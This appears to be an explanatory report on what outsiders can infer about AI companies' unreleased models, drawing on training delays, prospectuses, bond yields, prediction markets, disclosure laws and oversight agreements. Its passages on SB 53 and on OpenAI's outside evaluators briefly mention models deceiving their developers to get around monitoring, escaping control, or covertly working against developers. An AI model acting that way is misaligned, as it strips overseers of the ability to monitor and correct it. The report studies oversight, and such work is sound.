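Milgrom's model works better when a company publishes a vague statement about a number it clearly knows, as Anthropic did in August with "less than a factor of 2". A skeptical reader in the model would have assumed the highest figure the statement allowed, just under two, and would have been right.

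### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident prompted the decision. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

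Anthropic's shareholders, including its staff, bear the cost of the delay. thezvi puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16% lower. That is close to a worst case, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and use the idle chips for something else. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

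Anthropic could also have several reasons for the delay without having seen anything alarming. Better security protects its trade secrets from theft. The law that Amodei proposed alongside the delay would burden smaller companies trying to catch up. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. This is a sincere theory of how to improve an industry, but it also means that Anthropic recovers some of what it gives up by acting responsibly.

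Tech Trenches raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day when training begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on October 26, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus presented the delay to investors as a risk to revenue, five weeks before the public read about it as an act of caution.

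The AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also considered Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's forecasting model.

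| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

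The figures assume that the company imposes the waits on every new model as AI takes over research. The figures are small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is a little too low, but other research at Anthropic continues during those six weeks.

A small effect on AI progress suggests that Anthropic could afford the delay even if its managers weren't especially worried. It doesn't prove that the delay was cheap, because a company can lose sales without slowing the field. If a worried company would announce such a delay with probability 0.5 and an unworried one with probability 0.25, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise a 20% estimate that Anthropic's managers are seriously worried about the next model to 33%. The delay is weaker evidence about the date of AGI, since a company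 can fear theft or misaligned models without expecting AGI next year.

### Withheld releases

Holding back a finished model is a better signal, because outsiders can eventually see what the company gave up. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public until June, when it released a comparable model. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this. Partners with early access could confirm that the model was strong, and competitors had four months to catch up. Scarce chips and the fear of distillation could still explain part of the wait.

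OpenAI has made a similar sacrifice. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, a decision Rodriguez calls expensive. Outside testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took Astra's hacking ability seriously, but the release shows that competition limited how much this concern affected its decisions.

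Anthropic is now holding back some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. This decision is harder to assess than the Mythos case, because nobody outside the company knows how much those models would have earned. If Anthropic releases them in a few months, customers will be able to judge what it gave up.

### Risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus for risk factors, the section that warns investors what could go wrong, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors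 include human extinction*).

Anthropic risks very little by publishing these warnings, though they read like confessions. US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares to the public, and a warning helps protect a company from lawsuits if the danger materializes. A company would include the warning whether it gave the danger a 1% or a 30% chance, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

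The section's length can be misleading. After reading the filing closely, thezvi thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

A warning in a prospectus that something could happen is almost never false, so it is less useful than a statement of fact that could be false, such as a claim that Anthropic delayed a training run. For a reader looking for private information, the dates, incidents and contracts in the filing matter more than its most frightening sentences.

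### Spending commitments

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations and estimated that it might owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The fixed total is nearly seven times the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes one agreement under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI division about $3.1 billion a month for computing power. thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of the cloud contracts can't be canceled.

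Unlike the warnings, these promises would hurt a company that didn't believe in its own growth. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors slow growth could lead to defaults. Shareholders, lenders and unpaid suppliers would bear most of the loss from a default. Google and Amazon, two of the largest suppliers, also own Anthropic shares, so part of what they risk as investors comes back to them as sales to Anthropic.

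Ordinary demand could still cover the contracts without AGI. The Journal reports that the cloud deals run for seven to ten years. If the whole $895.4 billion falls due over a similar period, Anthropic will owe about $90 billion to $128 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was already running at $67 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by 33% to 90% to cover these commitments alone, and it grew by 45% in the third quarter.

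In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company with its timelines. Someone certain that AI would soon do the work of "a country of geniuses in a data center" might borrow as much as lenders allowed. But a company that builds for revenue in 2027 could go bankrupt if the revenue arrives in 2029, so Anthropic's restraint is consistent with either uncertainty about the date or a forecast its leaders don't fully believe.

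### What interest rates can reveal

Market prices combine the beliefs of many people who lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory:

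real interest rate ≈ impatience + (γ × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define the arrival of beneficial transformative AI, the real rate would be 31%.

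Share prices are a worse guide. Fast growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. If the markets were right, outsiders should discount the short timelines they heard from AI companies.

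Low rates are less decisive than this suggests, because a bond's price depends on an average over possible futures. Suppose growth has some chance of jumping from 2% to 30% in 15 years and otherwise stays at 2%. With the numbers above, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Chance that growth jumps in 15 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
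| 100% | 17% |

Ordinary news about inflation or government debt can easily move rates by 0.7 points, so investors could give AI a 20% chance of transforming the economy without anyone noticing it in the bond market. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth, but investors may still give it a substantial minority chance. Chow and colleagues show that higher growth expectations have gone with higher real rates, though past changes in growth were tiny compared with a jump to 30%.

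Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean producing more of what people already buy or producing things that don't exist yet. Someone who expects AI to develop treatments for aging in the 2040s might save more now to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

### Bond yields around model releases

Another way to use bond prices is to see how they change when new AI models come out. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined US government bonds around major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Yields, the returns bond buyers receive, fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. According to the theory, news that makes explosive growth or extinction seem closer should raise yields.

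Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the average release made investors expect slower growth, or see less chance of either extinction or extreme abundance. In their model, the yearly chance of either extreme fell by about 0.13 percentage points per release. Bond prices can't show which extreme became less likely, since money would stop mattering in both.

If that interpretation is right, new models usually disappointed investors, perhaps because the companies had led them to expect more. But the sample is small, and the releases aren't independent tests. Three came between November 3 and December 6, 2023, when yields were falling sharply as inflation eased. The result is statistically significant only if the release dates were effectively random. Yields also began to fall before the releases, which Andrews and Farboodi think may reflect early access by outside experts, but something else could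 equally have been moving the market.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the test to more open-weight models and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. This makes it harder to treat the earlier fall in yields as the market's general view of AI progress. Both studies predate the models that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration.

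### Insider trading in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. An insider who knows the answer can make money by trading, and the trades move the price toward the truth. If a price jumps from 20 to 60 cents with no public news, traders are treating something as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.

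Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. It also described an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which found that 13 new accounts bet more than $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the accounts belonged to insiders.

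Both cases suggest that private information helps predict what a company will do in the next few days or weeks. Prices in markets on the date of AGI are much less likely to reflect private information. A trader who put $100 into a contract that paid out in 2035 would give up about $55 in interest at 5% a year, and might then have to argue about whether AGI had arrived. An employee who is sure that AGI is close can profit more simply by keeping company shares.

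Large bets from new accounts can also mislead. Someone might place them for publicity or because they believed a false rumor. Still, a trader who is wrong loses the stake, so placing such a bet is riskier than giving an anonymous quotation.

### When insiders disagree

People who have seen AI companies' private evidence disagree about when AGI will arrive, so that evidence probably doesn't settle the question. The AI Futures Project gives only limited weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon, because many other researchers have longer timelines. Even the METR staff who reviewed Anthropic's data did not all agree that the company's pace had doubled.

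Likelihood ratios show what this disagreement implies. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI by 2028 a 1% chance, an optimist gives it 40%, and both learn the same secret.

| Strength of the secret (likelihood ratio) | Skeptic, starting at 1% | Optimist, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 is useful, but it leaves the two people far apart. A ratio of 10,000 would bring them together almost regardless of where they started. So if well-informed people keep disagreeing, the private evidence may still be useful, but it isn't strong enough to convince every reasonable person.

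This argument works only if the people who disagree have seen the same things. An engineer who works on a chatbot's interface may have long timelines because they have never seen the results of the latest training run. In early 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was publicly skeptical that AI would soon transform the economy, even though his company had unusually close access to OpenAI's technology. That was good evidence that OpenAI had nothing decisive to show its main partner at the time, but it doesn't help much in judging what Anthropic or OpenAI has built since.

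Insiders who doubt that AGI is near may be easier to believe than those who expect it soon. An employee who tells the public that AGI is far away contradicts the company's story and may lower the value of their shares, so they have less reason to say it insincerely. But reporters can find a few doubters, and a few people who are terrified, in any large company. A confidential poll of the staff with the widest access to internal results would be more informative than comments from either group. If nearly all of them gave similar dates, despite having disagreed before they saw the results, outsiders would have a strong reason to change their forecasts.

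## What must AI companies disclose about unreleased models?

In December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI required a company to tell the public how capable its unreleased models were. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules probably cover some internal models, but regulators there may learn little about what those models can do. Most of what outsiders knew about Model 2, or about the pace of research at OpenAI, came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

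### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and the report must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. It defines catastrophic risk as a serious chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

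A company that uses a model only in-house does not have to publish such a report. It must still publish a general framework that explains how it manages risks from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

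An earlier draft of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Another Assembly analysis describes a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, which the signed law doesn't contain.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. If a model breaks out of a test without harming anyone, the company must report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The state will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027.

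SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. To penalize wording like Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2", the attorney general would have to show that a statement about research speed was also about catastrophic risk, and that it misled people. A company can also be fined for breaking its own published framework, which gives some legal force to voluntary promises. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

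### Whom a whistleblower can tell

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has violated the act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

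Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October and reportedly accused them of giving information to an outside safety organization. If that account is right, this part of the law would give them little help. It also doesn't cover engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety, or contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill. California's general whistleblower law still protects ordinary employees who report violations of law to the authorities. None of these provisions protects someone who simply tells the public that an internal model is much better than people think.

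### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including the confidential summaries. Companies will send these to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and the office will publish a list of companies that have filed. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has no whistleblower section, but the office can write further reporting rules.

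The European position is harder to state. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) analyzes the EU AI Act and its code of practice as they stood in January. The act covers general-purpose models once a company places them on the market. According to an explanatory passage, a model also counts as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Companies usually connect internal models to tools and data, so Kwon and Casper think the act would cover most of those in real use. The exemption for scientific research shouldn't apply to a model that speeds up commercial AI development.

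Companies that sign the code give regulators a high-level safety framework, detailed reports on models they place on the market, and notice of serious incidents throughout a model's life. If Kwon and Casper read the act correctly, a heavily used internal model would seem to need a detailed report too. But they expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for models that are only used internally. European authorities have not yet settled the question.

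| Rules | What companies report about internal models | To whom, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services, every 3 months or on the company's own schedule | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office, within 15 days | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | New York's new office, every 3 months or on an agreed schedule | Nothing |
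| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The same office, within 72 hours | Anonymized yearly totals from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Safety framework and serious incidents, with detailed model reports uncertain | The EU's AI Office, when the framework changes or an incident happens | Summaries at most |

All three sets of rules are about danger, so a company can comply without disclosing its internal model's benchmark scores or how fast its research is going, except where its risk assessment depends on them.

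### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

The scope is unclear because a model can do useful work and contribute to research at the same time. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to write code and generate training data, which is both operation and development. The California and New York laws require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act later ruled out that reading by limiting "deploy" to access by third parties.

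Fixed assessments go out of date quickly. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code, giving it new tools and making specialized copies. Each change could be too small to require a new disclosure, even if together they make the model much more capable. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold between quarterly reports. The EU code requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

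Regulators also have few independent ways to find out which unreleased models exist. An internal model doesn't attract the complaints, outside tests and press coverage that a released product does. Both state laws require summaries but not the data behind them, and neither gives officials a way to check the summaries. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights. The half-dozen companies that matter are well known, but it is much harder for officials to know which models those companies have and whether the summaries are accurate. Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

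Federal officials learn some things that the public doesn't. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complained that the White House would share its evaluation criteria with a few large companies but not publish them.

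### The White House accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to send the reports to an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

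Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. By then they also "will aim to" have the board committee review their compliance.

Because the accord covers training, its auditors could see models long before release. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. Outsiders also learn nothing from a report to a company's board unless the company or the auditor publishes it.

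### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations that will work partly inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but also publish.

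Apollo, an outside evaluator, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team can use unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behavior, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, and it can speak only to staff OpenAI approves (Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026)). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

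Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition on publishing prevents careless remarks from becoming published findings, but it also means that employees' honest opinions about where the research is going probably won't reach the public.

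Sam Altman promised more than these agreements in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the agreements don't meet that pledge. The assessments are about whether OpenAI can control its models. They may also reveal a good deal about what those models can do, but unlike METR's October assessment of Anthropic, none is designed to measure how fast the company's research is speeding up.

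### What OpenAI's perplexity figures reveal

Six days later OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives the pretraining results of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Frontier companies usually treat such results as trade secrets.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen. For each token, the tester notes the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then averages over all N tokens:

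log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A model that always predicted correctly with complete certainty would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI tested on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

The probabilities below are geometric averages, calculated from the scores on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

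| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Model or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small because they are per token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about 10 billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

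The figures show that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly during 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all the progress between those two models came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. He also notes that OpenAI's next internal model is some way ahead of GPT-6.2. Outsiders therefore now have a measurement, on a fixed test, of how far OpenAI's unreleased model is ahead of its public one.

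Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or people may be assigning credit differently, and the perplexity scores can't be used to tell which.

The measure also misses most of the benefit of reasoning, and scores from companies that divide text into tokens differently aren't directly comparable. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining error if that score were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3.

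Pachocki's colleagues at OpenAI knew from a number the public didn't have that a better model was coming, but they couldn't use the curve to predict what it would be able to do. He writes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear near 0.7.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a score that none will exceed until their ability to monitor AI reaches some milestone. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. Microsoft has since published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test, so results from at least those two companies are comparable.

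### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A description of a training method is valuable to a rival, and Pachocki admits that even his bare scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. An internal model that can do research is also a target for foreign intelligence services, and each additional office that holds its details gives spies another place to steal them from. Fuller disclosure could speed up the AI race, which Anthropic gave as one reason for its redactions in METR's report. Vague rules could also burden harmless research, since almost any experiment with a new model is a form of internal use.

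The case for disclosure starts with companies' use of internal models to help build the next public ones. Decisions that outsiders can't see therefore affect how much time governments, employers and everyone else have to prepare. California's legislature found that some developers weren't reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argues that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI has published its own, and he wants Anthropic to do the same.

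Calvin's argument is stronger for a company's past scores than for its latest ones, because rivals can infer from a sudden improvement that a new approach works. Anthropic may also have a legal reason to wait. Its quiet period after the share offering lasts until December 14, and Mowshowitz points out that investors could ask why an important figure wasn't in the prospectus. Even so, a law could require companies to publish totals, trends and dates while letting them keep their methods secret.

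### Designs between secrecy and full publication

Several designs would give outsiders more without publishing everything. They differ in which claims about insiders they could test.

| Design | Do companies have stronger models than they have released? | Do staff know more about what is coming? | Do staff timelines for AGI deserve more trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to governments | Yes, but only officials see the answer | Partly, if the reports include trends | No |
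| Auditors who publish conclusions | Yes, for readers who trust the auditor | Partly | No |
| Standard metrics of research automation | Only indirectly | Partly, by showing whether research is changing | No, but they test one important assumption |
| Delayed publication of scores and forecasts | Yes, some months late | Yes | Only after years of results |

Confidential reporting protects secrets best. Stix and colleagues propose that a company write a system card before it starts using an advanced model internally and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Kwon and Casper suggest adding the underlying test data to California's summaries. Either change would require officials who can interpret the material and a secure place to keep it. The government would be better informed, but the public would have to guess from the government's actions what it had learned.

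Auditors can tell the public more, as METR did when it published its estimate for Anthropic, but readers can't check the reasoning if the company redacts the evidence. Rules like Apollo's, which let an auditor describe what the company withheld and how that limits the findings, at least help readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that every company could track, including the number of researchers, how researchers divide their time, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. It recommends combining several metrics because each can mislead. For example, a company that spends $4 billion on chips and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on chips, the share rises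 to 89%, whether AI has taken over researchers' work or the company is just training a bigger model.

They also suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide the most important developments. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace of research and the others didn't change, the total would rise by only 20%.

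Delayed publication would be the best test of whether staff have real foresight. A company could give an auditor its internal scores and its staff's forecasts for the next models, then publish both six months later. Outsiders could forecast the same scores from public data on the same day as the staff, and anyone could then compare the two groups' errors. The best open-weight models trail public frontier models by three to seven months, so after six months much of the information would be of little use to rivals. California already requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, so in some cases the material for later publication exists.

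At the current pace, the best models' time horizons would more than triple in the six months before the public saw the scores, so urgent warnings would need a faster route. Staff who predicted the next two models very well could still be wrong about AGI in 2030.
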